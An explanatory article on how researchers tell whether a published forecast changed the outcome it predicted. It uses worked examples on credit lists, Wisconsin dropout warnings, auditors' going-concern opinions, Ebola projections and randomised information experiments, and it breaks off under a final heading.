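# How to Tell Whether a Published Forecast Changed the Outcome It Predicted

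## What does it mean for a forecast to change its own outcome?

A published forecast can change its own outcome when the people it concerns act on it and so alter what it predicted, such as next year's inflation or the size of an epidemic. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes a stock example in philosophy from a 1963 paper by Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and use their land for something else, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise a little.

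In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority would set off activity that changed the outcome, so theory and statistics alone could never forecast an economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace modern research on the subject back to him. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief leads people to behave in ways that make it true.

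It can be hard to tell afterward why a forecast came true. The forecaster may have known something, or people may have acted on the forecast and brought the outcome about.

### Two worlds

The *influence* of a forecast is the difference between what happens after the forecaster publishes it and what would have happened, under the same starting conditions, if the forecaster had not. The case without publication is the *counterfactual*, a term that also covers the case in which the forecaster published a different number. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publication makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if publication makes it less likely. If publication does not change the likelihood, the effect is null.

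A forecast's *information content* is what someone could learn from it about an outcome that would have happened without it. This is separate from the forecast's influence, because a forecast that nobody sees can have high information content but has no influence.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij write P(Y | do(F)) for the probability of outcome Y when someone sets the forecast to F. This can differ from P(Y | F), the frequency of Y among cases that happened to receive forecast F, because forecasters give gloomy forecasts to firms already in trouble, for example. The influence of publishing F is P(Y | do(F)) − P(Y | do(no forecast)).

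Some older definitions are stricter. Buck counted a prediction as reflexive only if keeping it private would have changed whether it was true. In 2011, Matthew Kopec required only that publication change the probability of the event. Kopec's definition suits most modern forecasts better, since a forecast such as a 30% chance of default is not shown to be true or false by whether the borrower defaults. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), an analysis of prediction markets, uses the same standard, under which a public price need only raise the probability of an outcome, not guarantee it.

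The definitions conflict when a prediction causes an outcome that would have happened anyway. Suppose a teacher expects a pupil to do well and sets harder work, and the pupil does well because of it. Without the expectation, the pupil would have found some other motivation and done just as well. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy because the prediction caused the pupil's success. By the two-worlds definition, the prediction had no influence on that success.

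### Why accuracy is no evidence of influence

Suppose an agency examines 1,000 firms and publishes a list of 100 it considers risky, predicting that 30 of them will default within the year. Thirty of them do, as do 18 of the 900 unlisted firms, or 2%. The agency's record looks excellent because the listed firms defaulted at fifteen times the rate of the others. But at least three different sequences of events could have produced these figures.

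| History | Defaults among the 100 marked firms, list unpublished | Defaults among them, list published | Influence (percentage points) | Information content (gap to the 2% rate, in points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null effect | 30 | 30 | 0 | 28 |
| Self-fulfilling | 12 | 30 | +18 | 10 |
| Self-defeating | 45 | 30 | −15 | 43 |

In the null history, all 30 firms that defaulted would have done so without the list. In the self-fulfilling history, banks read the list and called in their loans, and 18 firms that would have survived defaulted. In the self-defeating history, 45 firms were heading for default, and the list frightened the owners of 15 into putting in fresh money. If publication leaves the other 900 firms alone, the observed gap of 28 points is the sum of information content and influence, which is 28 + 0 in the first history, 10 + 18 in the second and 43 − 15 in the third. All three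 histories produce the same spreadsheet of marks and defaults, and data on ten million firms in the same proportions would still fit all three equally well. Researchers have worked out formally what further assumptions would separate them.

The agency could predict 30 defaults when 45 firms were heading for default by allowing for the reaction to its forecast. Let *p* be the published number of defaults. Suppose the actual number is 30 whatever *p* is in the null history, 12 + 0.6*p* in the self-fulfilling one, and 45 − 0.5*p* in the self-defeating one. When *p* = 30, the actual number is 30 in all three.

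Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, and both lie within fixed bounds, there is at least one forecast that will come true when published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a square, in which any unbroken line drawn from the left edge to the right edge must cross the diagonal. This answers Morgenstern's objection. It also means that a forecaster who knows how the audience will react can be exactly right while pushing the outcome a long way in either direction.

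Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways a forecast can be accurate learning and steering. A forecaster learns by predicting well in the world as it stands, and steers by moving the world towards the prediction. In the self-fulfilling history above, the agency's list would have been wrong by 18 firms if the agency had not published it, and steering removed all of that error.

Steering can work even without learning. King and Mertens imagine a software bug that makes a police force's predictions of crime "hotspots" essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the hotspots, the officers record more crime there, and at the end of the month the predictions look accurate. Another captain rotates different officers through the hotspots without increasing patrols, and finds that the predictions are worthless. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) reports a similar effect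 in an experiment, where showing people fundamentally erroneous algorithmic scores of themselves moved their behaviour towards the scores.

### The warning that people heed

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a forecast because it didn't come true. Suppose the agency is right that 30 of its 100 marked firms would default if the list weren't published, but owners and banks act on the published list and only 3 do. Publication prevented 27 defaults, but a critic who only compares the prediction with the outcome would conclude that the agency overstated the risk tenfold.

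Hospitals face this problem when they evaluate prediction models. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of a fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patients' blood pressure stays stable. When the model is later evaluated, it appears to have overestimated the risk.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) use a hypothetical example to describe the opposite case, a forecast that helps bring about the outcome it predicts. A hospital gives palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.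 Those patients die sooner, and the model then separates long from short survivors better than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove more generally, in a simplified setting, that a model whose probabilities match outcomes both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes.

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa shows how hard it is to tell whether a forecast didn't come true because people acted on it or because it was simply wrong. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for underreporting. The final count for the whole epidemic was 28,610 (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017, *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*). Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, credit the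 projection with helping to trigger a massive global response. Both worked at the CDC, but Chowell and colleagues, who did not, also think the dire early estimates were probably the catalyst for that response.

At least part of the gap has a rival explanation. Chowell and colleagues found that local outbreaks grew more slowly than exponentially from early on, and that in the Guinean district where the epidemic most likely began, this slower growth preceded any large-scale intervention. A model that assumed exponential growth would therefore have overshot even without help from abroad. Estimates of averted cases don't settle the matter either. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) compare the roughly 23,000 cases projected for Liberia by 31 October 2014 with the 6,525 reported, and estimate that treatment units alone prevented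 2,244 cases. That estimate comes from the same model whose growth assumption is in question.

Strictly speaking, the CDC's projection was not wrong, because the agency's *Questions and Answers* on the estimates explained that the large numbers held only "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior". Boeken and colleagues use a simplified Covid example to show why such conditional forecasts are useful. If the government orders social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works, then no single probability can be right, but it can be right to forecast many cases without distancing and few with it. Conditional forecasts solve the problem when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing besides the action's own effect links the action to the outcome.

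Feedback can also give economic forecasters a reason to bias their forecasts. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) models inflation as the sum of the state of the economy, the policymaker's action and random noise, where the action depends on the forecast. If the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will react, an unbiased forecast is best. If not, a more extreme forecast leads to a larger and less predictable reaction, so even a forecaster who cares only about accuracy does best to publish a number somewhat closer to zero. Economists using a standard test would attribute the resulting systematic bias to irrationality. Inflation forecasts by the US Federal Reserve's staff show a bias that changed sign over the decades, and Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu offer feedback as one of several explanations.

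### From publication to outcome

A published forecast usually changes an outcome when people notice it, believe it, and act on it in a way that affects the outcome. Any of these steps can fail. A bank may never see the agency's list, or may see it and distrust it. It may trust the list but be bound by contract to keep lending. Or it may stop lending to the firm, which then finds another lender.

Evidence for one link therefore does not establish the next. An experiment that finds a large effect on beliefs, for example, does not show that the forecast changed the outcome. Even when every link looks strong, the overall effect can be small. If half the banks notice the list, half of those believe it, half of the believers withdraw credit, and half the firms that lose credit fail as a result, the list causes only one in sixteen of the marked firms to fail.

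One real case comes from the 2016 US presidential election. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes a New York Times article about James Comey, then director of the FBI, who wrote to Congress days before the vote to say he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that his assumption that she would win had been a factor. This is good evidence that his belief influenced his decision, but it does not show that published forecasts led him to that belief or that his letter changed the result.

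A forecast may also change something other than the quantity it predicts. In King and Mertens's example, when police send extra patrols to a predicted hotspot, recorded crime can rise while crime itself stays the same, because officers notice more of what was already going on. A hurricane forecast may well change how many people die in the storm, though it can't change the storm itself. So saying that a forecast "had an effect" means little without saying which outcome it affected.

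### Research designs

We cannot observe what would have happened if a published forecast had stayed private. Harel therefore proposes giving up counterfactual tests and checking whether a theory's predictions held before people believed them and failed afterwards. The comparison is worth making, but it still relies on a counterfactual, because it assumes that nothing else changed. If 12 marked firms defaulted last year, when the list was private, and 30 defaulted this year, when it was public, the cause may be the list or a recession. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* raises the same objection to before-and-after studies of hospital models.

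A comparison of marked and unmarked firms in a single year is distorted by a *confounder*, something that affects both the forecast and the outcome and so links them even if the forecast has no influence. Losing a big customer, for instance, may both ruin a firm and lead the agency to mark it. Researchers have a handful of standard ways to deal with these problems, all of which use one group to stand in for another's counterfactual.

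Random assignment is the cleanest way to measure the mark's influence. A researcher tosses a coin for each of the 100 risky firms to decide whether its bank sees the mark. The tosses don't depend on the firms' health, so with enough firms, a difference in defaults between the two groups is due to the mark.

An *event study* compares prices just after an announcement with the prices expected without it. For shares, researchers measure the *abnormal return*, the part of a share's return that general market movements do not explain. If the market rises 1% on the day the list appears and a marked firm that normally moves with the market falls 4%, its abnormal return is −5%. Using a short period excludes most other news, but the fall may reflect what the agency knew about the firm as much as any harm the list will do.

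*Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change in an unexposed group from the change in a similar exposed group over the same period. If defaults per 100 risky firms rise from 12 to 30 in a region where the agency starts publishing, and from 12 to 17 in a region where it does not, the estimated effect is 18 − 5 = 13 defaults per 100 firms. The method assumes what *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) calls parallel trends, meaning that without publication, defaults would have changed by the same amount in both regions. Researchers usually check that the trends were parallel before publication, but as *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out, they can still diverge afterward for some other reason.

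An *instrument* is a source of variation in the forecast that affects the outcome only through the forecast. Suppose the agency assigns files to analysts by rota, and the share of firms marked is 20 percentage points higher under strict analysts than under lenient ones. If the default rate is also 3.6 points higher under strict analysts, the implied effect of a mark is to raise the default rate by 3.6 / 0.20 = 18 points for firms whose mark depended on which analyst got the file.

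*Regression discontinuity* compares cases just above and just below a cut-off that determines which forecast they receive. If the agency marks every firm whose risk score is 70 or more, firms at 69 and 70 should be nearly alike except for the mark. A jump in defaults at 70 then measures the mark's influence, though only for firms near the cut-off.

The last three designs often rely on a *natural experiment*, an event or rule outside the researcher's control that varies exposure to forecasts for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The usual dispute is whether those reasons really are unrelated, and a *placebo test* is one way to check. The researcher repeats the analysis where the forecast can't have an effect, for example on defaults at a cut-off of 60, where the agency changes nothing. If an "effect" appears there too, the method is measuring something other than the forecast's effect.

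## How can a forecast's influence be separated from the information it carries?

Each of these designs needs variation in the forecast that doesn't come from the causes of the outcome. Researchers often can't create this variation and have only records of what the forecaster knew, what the forecast was and what happened next. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows when such records are enough to measure the forecast's influence.

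Their model describes a case, such as a loan, with three quantities. X stands for its features, for example the borrower's income and debts. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the prediction, which a rule computes from the features, sometimes with a random element. Y is the outcome, and it depends on both:

Y = g(X, Ŷ) + noise

A low income can make repayment harder directly. It can also lead the lender to predict default and charge a higher interest rate, which makes repayment harder still.

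Researchers want to estimate

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

which is the average outcome for cases with features x if someone set the prediction to ŷ, regardless of what the rule would have produced. The difference between this average at two values of ŷ, with x held fixed, is the influence of publishing one forecast instead of the other.

### Why a fixed rule hides influence

Most prediction software applies a fixed rule, so two borrowers with identical features always get the same prediction. The records then contain only one prediction ŷ for each set of features x, so they can't show how the same kind of borrower fares under a different prediction. For example, a lender might use the rule ŷ = 2x to predict the eventual loss y on a loan, where x measures the borrower's debts. If the recorded losses also average 2x, at least three explanations fit.

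| Explanation | Average loss in the records | Effect of raising the prediction by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 2x | 2x | 0 |
| y = x + 0.5ŷ | 2x | +0.5 |
| y = 3x − 0.5ŷ | 2x | −0.5 |

They fit every loan equally well, because ŷ always equals 2x. They differ only in what would happen if the lender changed the prediction without changing the debts. That has never happened, so more records of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart.

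Greater accuracy can make a forecast's influence harder to separate from the information it carries. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) point out in *Actions Have Consequences* that a prediction rule is meant to put unlike cases into different groups, so the more accurate the rule, the less comparable the groups are.

Adding the prediction to a statistical model as one more input does not separate its influence from the information it carries. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried this in simulations based on US census data. When the predictions came from a fixed linear rule, the fitted model assigned the whole pattern in the data to the prediction. When they switched to a new rule, the model made larger errors than one that ignored predictions.

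### When records are enough

The simplest way to separate the two is to make the predictions partly random. If the lender adds noise to each score, borrowers with the same features get different predictions, and any systematic difference in how they fare is due to the prediction. Small amounts of noise were enough in the simulations, though these assumed that influence was proportional to the size of the prediction. Without such an assumption, records can be used to estimate only the effects of predictions that had some chance of being made. For example, varying a credit score by two points either way doesn't show what would happen if it moved by fifty.

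Lenders can't easily randomise their predictions, because regulation stops them from setting interest rates at random. Some organisations add noise to their predictions to protect privacy, which would serve just as well. Economists use weather forecast errors as instruments for a similar reason.

Randomisation also takes a lot of cases when the influence is small. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a formula for yes-or-no outcomes. If a share *a* of cases has the outcome under one prediction and a share *b* under the other, the number of cases needed in each group is

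N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

For default rates of 12% and 30%, this gives about 40 firms per group, and for rates of 10% and 11%, about 7,200. At these minimum sizes, the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so a study would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting the effect four times in five would take roughly twice as many firms.

Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. They found an effect for men in the full data, but the method detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. A null result can also occur because effects cancel out, since a forecast that ruins some firms and rescues others may leave the average unchanged.

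Even a fixed rule's influence can be measured if the rule is more complicated than the direct relationship between features and outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a rule *overparameterised*. Suppose the lender's rule is ŷ = 2x + x² and the true relationship is y = x + 0.5ŷ, so the records show an average loss of 2x + 0.5x². If the direct effect of debts on losses is linear, the x² term can only have come through the prediction, so each unit of predicted loss must add 0.5 to the actual loss. But if the direct effect is curved, the same records could also fit a prediction with no influence, and they could not show that the assumption of a linear effect was wrong.

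Evidence of a forecast's influence is usually more convincing when the predictions come in categories, such as "safe" and "risky" borrowers. As long as borrowers' features affect repayment smoothly, researchers can estimate the label's influence with regression discontinuity, which compares borrowers just on either side of the cut-off between categories. Estimating the influence on borrowers far from the cut-off requires a stronger assumption, that the label adds the same amount to everyone's outcome, whatever the direct effect of their features. Credit ratings also have such cut-offs, because they come in grades.

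The model also depends on two assumptions that often fail for public forecasts. The first is that a prediction about one borrower doesn't affect other borrowers. This is doubtful for banks, since a forecast that one will fail may start a run on others, and it makes little sense for a national growth forecast, where everyone sees the same number and there is only one outcome. The second is that the researcher has data on everything that affects both the prediction and the outcome. Getting that data is feasible when the forecaster is a computer program with saved inputs, but not when it is an auditor who has spent weeks talking to a company's managers.

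### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin ran a computerized Dropout Early Warning System for middle-school students from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) tested whether the system's warnings changed who graduated.

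The system used more than 40 features, such as test scores and family income, to estimate each student's probability of finishing high school on time, and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. The state advised schools to help the high-risk students first, so it wanted the high-risk label to be self-defeating.

Comparing graduation rates across the labels shows only that the labels were informative. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, against 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. To isolate the effect of the label, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cut-offs. The system put a margin of about 0.03 on either side of each score. It labelled a student high risk if the whole range lay below 0.785, low risk if the whole range lay above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. A student with a score of 0.754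 was therefore labelled high risk and one with 0.756 moderate risk, though the two were otherwise much alike.

The researchers compared students within 0.01 of each boundary, in districts where staff logged on at least once a year. They fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the boundary.

| Change of label | Students | Estimated effect on on-time graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
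|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |

High-risk students graduated far less often than moderate-risk ones, but the label itself seems, if anything, to have helped them. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The warnings may still have worked, and an effect of five points would matter a great deal. Perdomo and colleagues compare it to moving a student from a school at the 35th percentile for graduation to one at the 85th.

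The uncertainty comes partly from the design, which requires estimating how much of the difference between the two sides is due to the score itself. Assigning the labels to the same 1,888 students by coin toss would have reduced the margin of error from nearly 7 points either way to roughly 3.5. Perdomo and colleagues also tried Mendler-Dünner's approach, checking whether adding the scores to all the other features improved predictions of graduation, but that test was inconclusive too.

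Even a precise estimate would compare one label with another, not Wisconsin with and without the system. A counsellor who moves attention from a student just above the boundary to one just below it widens the gap between them without helping the school as a whole. The estimate also covers only students near the boundary, and many of the students in most danger have much lower scores.

If the true effect is small, it would be hard to find out why. About two-thirds of districts logged on regularly, so staff were at least looking at the scores. But the state never told schools exactly how to act on them, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response.

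The scores were also too pessimistic. White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. Forecasting error probably explains most of that 45-point gap. For schools' responses to the labels to explain it, the labels' effect on these students would have to be about four times the upper end of the confidence interval for their effect at the high-risk boundary.

### Auditors' warnings of bankruptcy

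Auditors forecast without a published score or cut-off, and researchers cannot ask them to issue their opinions at random. When auditors seriously doubt that a company will keep operating for at least another year, they issue a *going-concern opinion*. Hardies, Vandenhaute and Breesch (2018), in *An Analysis of Auditors' Going-Concern Reporting Accuracy in Private Firms*, explain how this opinion could make the company more or less likely to fail. It makes loans harder to get and worsens their terms, so it may cause the failure of a company that would otherwise have survived. It may also help a company survive, for instance by prompting its owners to put in more money, and accuracy statistics then count the opinion as a false alarm.

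Auditors may withhold a warning because they fear it would cause the client to fail. If so, the companies that receive warnings are not typical, because those most vulnerable to a warning tend not to get one.

Researchers have often dealt with this by matching companies. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* compares US companies that received a going concern opinion with others that did not but were in similar distress on the study's measures. The companies with opinions went bankrupt more often, which the paper presents as evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Hardies and colleagues cite two Belgian studies that also report self-fulfilment, and suggest that it may matter more for private companies because they have fewer ways to raise money. But researchers can only match companies on what they can measure. Two companies with the same published accounts can look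 very different to an auditor who has read a letter from one company's bank.

Papakostas and colleagues (2021), in *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?*, compare several ways of allowing for such private information. One is the *bivariate probit* model, which gives each company two hidden scores:

opinion score = a₀ + a₁x + e₁

bankruptcy score = b₀ + b₁x + γG + e₂

Here x stands for the company's measured characteristics, and G is 1 if the auditor issued an opinion and 0 if not. The auditor issues an opinion when the opinion score is above zero, and the company goes bankrupt when the bankruptcy score is above zero. The errors e₁ and e₂ stand for everything that x leaves out. By assumption, they follow a joint normal distribution, a two-dimensional bell curve, with correlation ρ. Bad news that only the auditor sees raises both scores and so contributes to ρ, while γ measures the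 opinion's influence.

γ and ρ are hard to separate because both make opinions and bankruptcies occur together. Among companies with the same x, the records contain three independent numbers: the share with an opinion, and the bankruptcy rates with and without one. But the model has four unknowns for those companies, which are γ, ρ and the levels of the two scores. Without an instrument, the missing information has to come from the assumptions that both scores change linearly with x and that the errors are exactly normal. There is no reason specific to auditing to believe either assumption, and if they are wrong, the estimate of γ may be badly wrong too.

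### How much do auditors know?

A *sensitivity analysis* shows how a forecast's estimated influence changes with the amount of private information the forecaster is assumed to have. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies that look identical on paper, auditors issue opinions on 100. Of these, 20 go bankrupt, as do 9 of the other 900. The *risk ratio*, the bankruptcy rate with an opinion divided by the rate without one, is 20.

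Now suppose 50 of the companies have a hidden problem, such as a lender about to pull out, and auditors issued opinions on 40 of those 50. The effect of the opinions depends on how likely the hidden problem is to make a company fail on its own. The table assumes that an opinion multiplies every company's risk by the same factor.

| Assumed bankruptcy rate with the hidden problem but no opinion | Bankruptcies among the 100 companies had they received no opinion | Actual bankruptcies among them | Risk ratio due to the opinion |
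|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 40% | 16.3 | 20 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 32.1 | 20 | 0.6 |

The same records are consistent with opinions that cause 19 bankruptcies and with opinions that prevent 12.

Papakostas and colleagues apply a more elaborate version to the records of real companies. They first use machine learning to estimate how often each combination of opinion and bankruptcy occurs among companies with given characteristics, without assuming linear relationships. They then assume a distribution for the auditor's private information, which affects the chances of both an opinion and a bankruptcy, and calculate how strongly the opinion would have to influence bankruptcy to reproduce the estimated frequencies.

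The logic is the same as in the table. The more bad news we assume auditors have seen in private, the less influence their opinions need to have to reproduce the same frequencies. A reader's estimate of that influence should therefore depend on how much private information the reader thinks auditors have.

A risk ratio also doesn't show how many more companies go bankrupt. Multiplying a risk of 0.1% by 4 adds 3 bankruptcies per 1,000 companies, whereas multiplying a risk of 10% by 1.5 adds 50.

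Papakostas and colleagues assume that an opinion never makes bankruptcy less likely, so a risk ratio above 1 from their analysis would not be evidence against a self-defeating effect. In the invented example, that assumption would rule out the bottom row of the table before anyone had looked at the data. Their analysis can estimate the size of a self-fulfilling effect, but it cannot find a self-defeating one, even if the companies an opinion helps to survive, which Hardies and colleagues have in mind, outnumber the ones it ruins. The bivariate probit does not have this restriction, since γ can be negative.

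### E-values

Papakostas and colleagues also compare their results with the *E-value*, which does not require anyone to choose a distribution for the private information. An E-value measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a risk ratio completely. Suppose the factor is E times as common among companies with an opinion as among those without, and also multiplies the risk of bankruptcy by E. By itself it can then produce a risk ratio of at most E² / (2E − 1). Setting this equal to the observed ratio RR and solving gives

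E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For the ratio of 20 in the example, E is about 39.5. A factor with a weaker link to opinions needs a stronger link to bankruptcy. The hidden problem in the example is 36 times as common among companies with an opinion, and it would have to multiply the risk of bankruptcy by about 108 to account for the whole ratio.

A large E-value is weaker evidence of influence for bankruptcy than it would be elsewhere. In most medical research, a hidden factor that multiplied a risk by 40 would be hard to believe in. But bankruptcy is rare, and a single fact can determine whether it happens. If one company in 100 fails in a normal year, a private fact that makes failure 90% likely multiplies the risk by 90, and facts like that lead auditors to issue opinions.

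An E-value also covers only the case in which influence is zero, while the sensitivity analysis gives an estimate of influence for each assumed amount of private information. To narrow those estimates, researchers would need evidence of what auditors knew when they signed, such as their working papers, because more years of data on opinions and bankruptcies would not show this.

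## What do people and firms do when forecasts are handed out at random?

Auditors know things about a company that researchers don't, so it is hard to tell whether auditors' warnings cause bankruptcies. An *information-provision experiment* avoids this problem because the researcher decides at random who sees which forecast.

### How the experiments work

*How Do Expectations about the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?* (Roth and Wohlfart, 2020) describes an online survey of 1,124 Americans in full-time work in the summer of 2017. The survey had four steps.

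1. **Measure prior beliefs.** Participants gave the probability that the US economy would shrink in the last quarter of the year. The median answer was 40%, while the median professional forecaster said 15%.
2. **Randomise the forecast.** Each participant saw one of two real forecasts from a survey of professionals. One put the probability at 35% and the other at 5%.
3. **Measure updated beliefs.** About ten minutes later, participants gave the probability again. On average they had moved about a third of the way towards the forecast they saw, which left the two groups about 10 points apart.
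4. **Follow behaviour.** Participants described their spending plans, and two weeks later 737 of them reported what they had bought.

Every participant saw either a pessimistic or an optimistic forecast. Seeing any forecast might make people more certain, or start them worrying about recessions, but these side effects should be the same in both groups. Because no group went without a forecast, the experiment can't show what would have happened without one.

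Prior beliefs matter because the same forecast can be good news for one person and bad news for another. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, offered farmers in the Indian state of Telangana a forecast of when the 2022 monsoon would arrive. They randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered the forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to be offered nothing. To measure beliefs, they asked each farmer to spread ten beans across the two-week periods in which the monsoon might arrive.

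The forecast was for an average monsoon start date. This was bad news for the third of farmers who expected the earliest monsoon, since a later start shortens the growing season, and good news for the third who expected the latest. Compared with similar farmers who had no forecast, those who got bad news planted 22% less land and those who got good news planted 21% more. Averaged over all farmers, the effects on farming mostly cancel out.

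Farmers without a forecast came to expect a later monsoon over the weeks between the two surveys. Those offered the forecast ended up expecting a date 26% closer to the forecast than the other group did, partly because the forecast kept their expectations from drifting. A before-and-after comparison of only the farmers offered the forecast would have missed this, which is another reason the study needed a group without one.

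### Dividing by the change in beliefs

Suppose researchers show some shopkeepers a forecast that local sales will grow by 2%, and others a forecast of 8%. Afterwards the first group expects growth of 3% on average and the second expects 5%. In the first group 40% hire an assistant, and in the second 46% do. The effect of expecting one more point of growth is

(46 − 40) / (5 − 3) = 3 percentage points.

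This is the same calculation as for the strict and lenient analysts, with the randomly chosen forecast as the instrument. Dividing instead by the 6-point gap between the forecasts gives 1 percentage point, which is the effect of *showing* people a forecast one point higher. The two answers differ because the shopkeepers only partly believed what they read.

Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2025), in *Betting on the House*, used this method on a much bigger decision. In June 2019 they posted letters to 57,910 American homeowners whose homes were on the market. Every letter gave the median price of similar homes nearby. Four in five also gave a price growth rate, chosen at random from the change over the past year, the change over the past two years, and three statistical forecasts. For two-bedroom homes in one postcode, these rates ranged from 1.2% to 4.1% a year. All the figures were genuine, so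 the researchers could shift expectations without deceiving anyone.

Owners who expect prices to rise have a reason to hold out for a better offer. In public records, each extra point of growth in the letter lowered the chance of a sale within 12 weeks by 0.35 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 37%. Bottan and Perez-Truglia could not ask tens of thousands of owners what they expected, so they showed the same information to 1,404 other people in a survey. Each extra point raised those people's expectations by 0.205 points, which implies that each point of expected growth lowered the chance of a sale by about 1.7 percentage points (0.35 / 0.205). Allowing for owners who didn't read the letter in time raises the estimate to 2.63. Both estimates assume that the sellers reacted to the figures as the survey participants did.

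The estimate of 2.63 measures how strongly an expectation affects behavior. The estimate of 0.35 is more relevant for judging a forecast's influence, because real audiences also leave forecasts unread or only half believe them.

### Plans, reports and records

Stated plans are the weakest evidence about behaviour. In Roth and Wohlfart's experiment, a 10-point rise in the perceived chance of a recession lowered participants' planned growth in everyday spending by 13% of a standard deviation, but their reported spending two weeks later showed no detectable cut. A real cut may have been too small to detect, because the measure compared single weeks and included irregular purchases such as clothes.

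The same 10-point rise did make participants 5 percentage points less likely to report having bought any shares. But only 54 people in the optimistic group and 41 in the pessimistic group had bought any, so this result depends on a small number of people.

Chopra, Roth and Wohlfart (2025) randomly showed American households different expert forecasts of long-run growth in home prices. They tracked spending with data from home scanners, which depends less on memory. Renters who came to expect faster growth spent less, while homeowners did not change their spending. The researchers suggest that owners expected to be richer but also to face higher housing costs, and that the two effects offset each other.

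The Indian farmers also reported their own decisions, in a survey in November. Good-news farmers said they had spent 31% more on seed, labour and other inputs, but their profits were no higher than those of similar farmers without the forecast. The monsoon arrived when predicted, but floods hit the state in July, and these farmers had more to lose. Among those who escaped the floods, the estimated gain was about $500, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The forecast changed what farmers did, but it could not affect when the monsoon came.

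The Bank of Italy has run an experiment inside its quarterly survey of about 1,000 firms. From 2012, the Bank told a random two-thirds of the firms the latest inflation rate before asking what inflation they expected, and didn't tell the rest. The rate was not a forecast, but it affected the firms' own forecasts. When the reported rate was one percentage point higher, informed firms expected inflation over the next year to be 0.57 points higher.

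*Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2020) used this to estimate what firms do when they expect inflation to be one percentage point higher. The table gives estimates from the 2019 version.

| Outcome | Source | Whole period, 2012–2018 | From late 2014, with interest rates near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in the firm's prices | Firm's report | +0.2 points after 3 months, then fading | +0.7 points, lasting at least 9 months |
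| Number of employees | Firm's report | −0.5% after 6 months, −1% after 12 | No clear effect |
| Share of overdraft limit in use | Credit register | +0.8 points after 3 months, nearly +2 after 12 | +2.2 points after 6 months, nearly +3 after 9 |
| Investment over the next year | Firm's plan | Lower | Higher |

The published article also reports that firms reduced their capital, which fits their plans to invest less.

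Even official records can mislead if they cover only part of a decision. In *Inflation Expectations and Corporate Borrowing Decisions*, Ropele, Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2022) found that firms shifted from long-term loans to short-term ones, but their total demand for loans did not change. The overdraft figures alone suggest that firms borrowed more.

### Participants who guess the purpose

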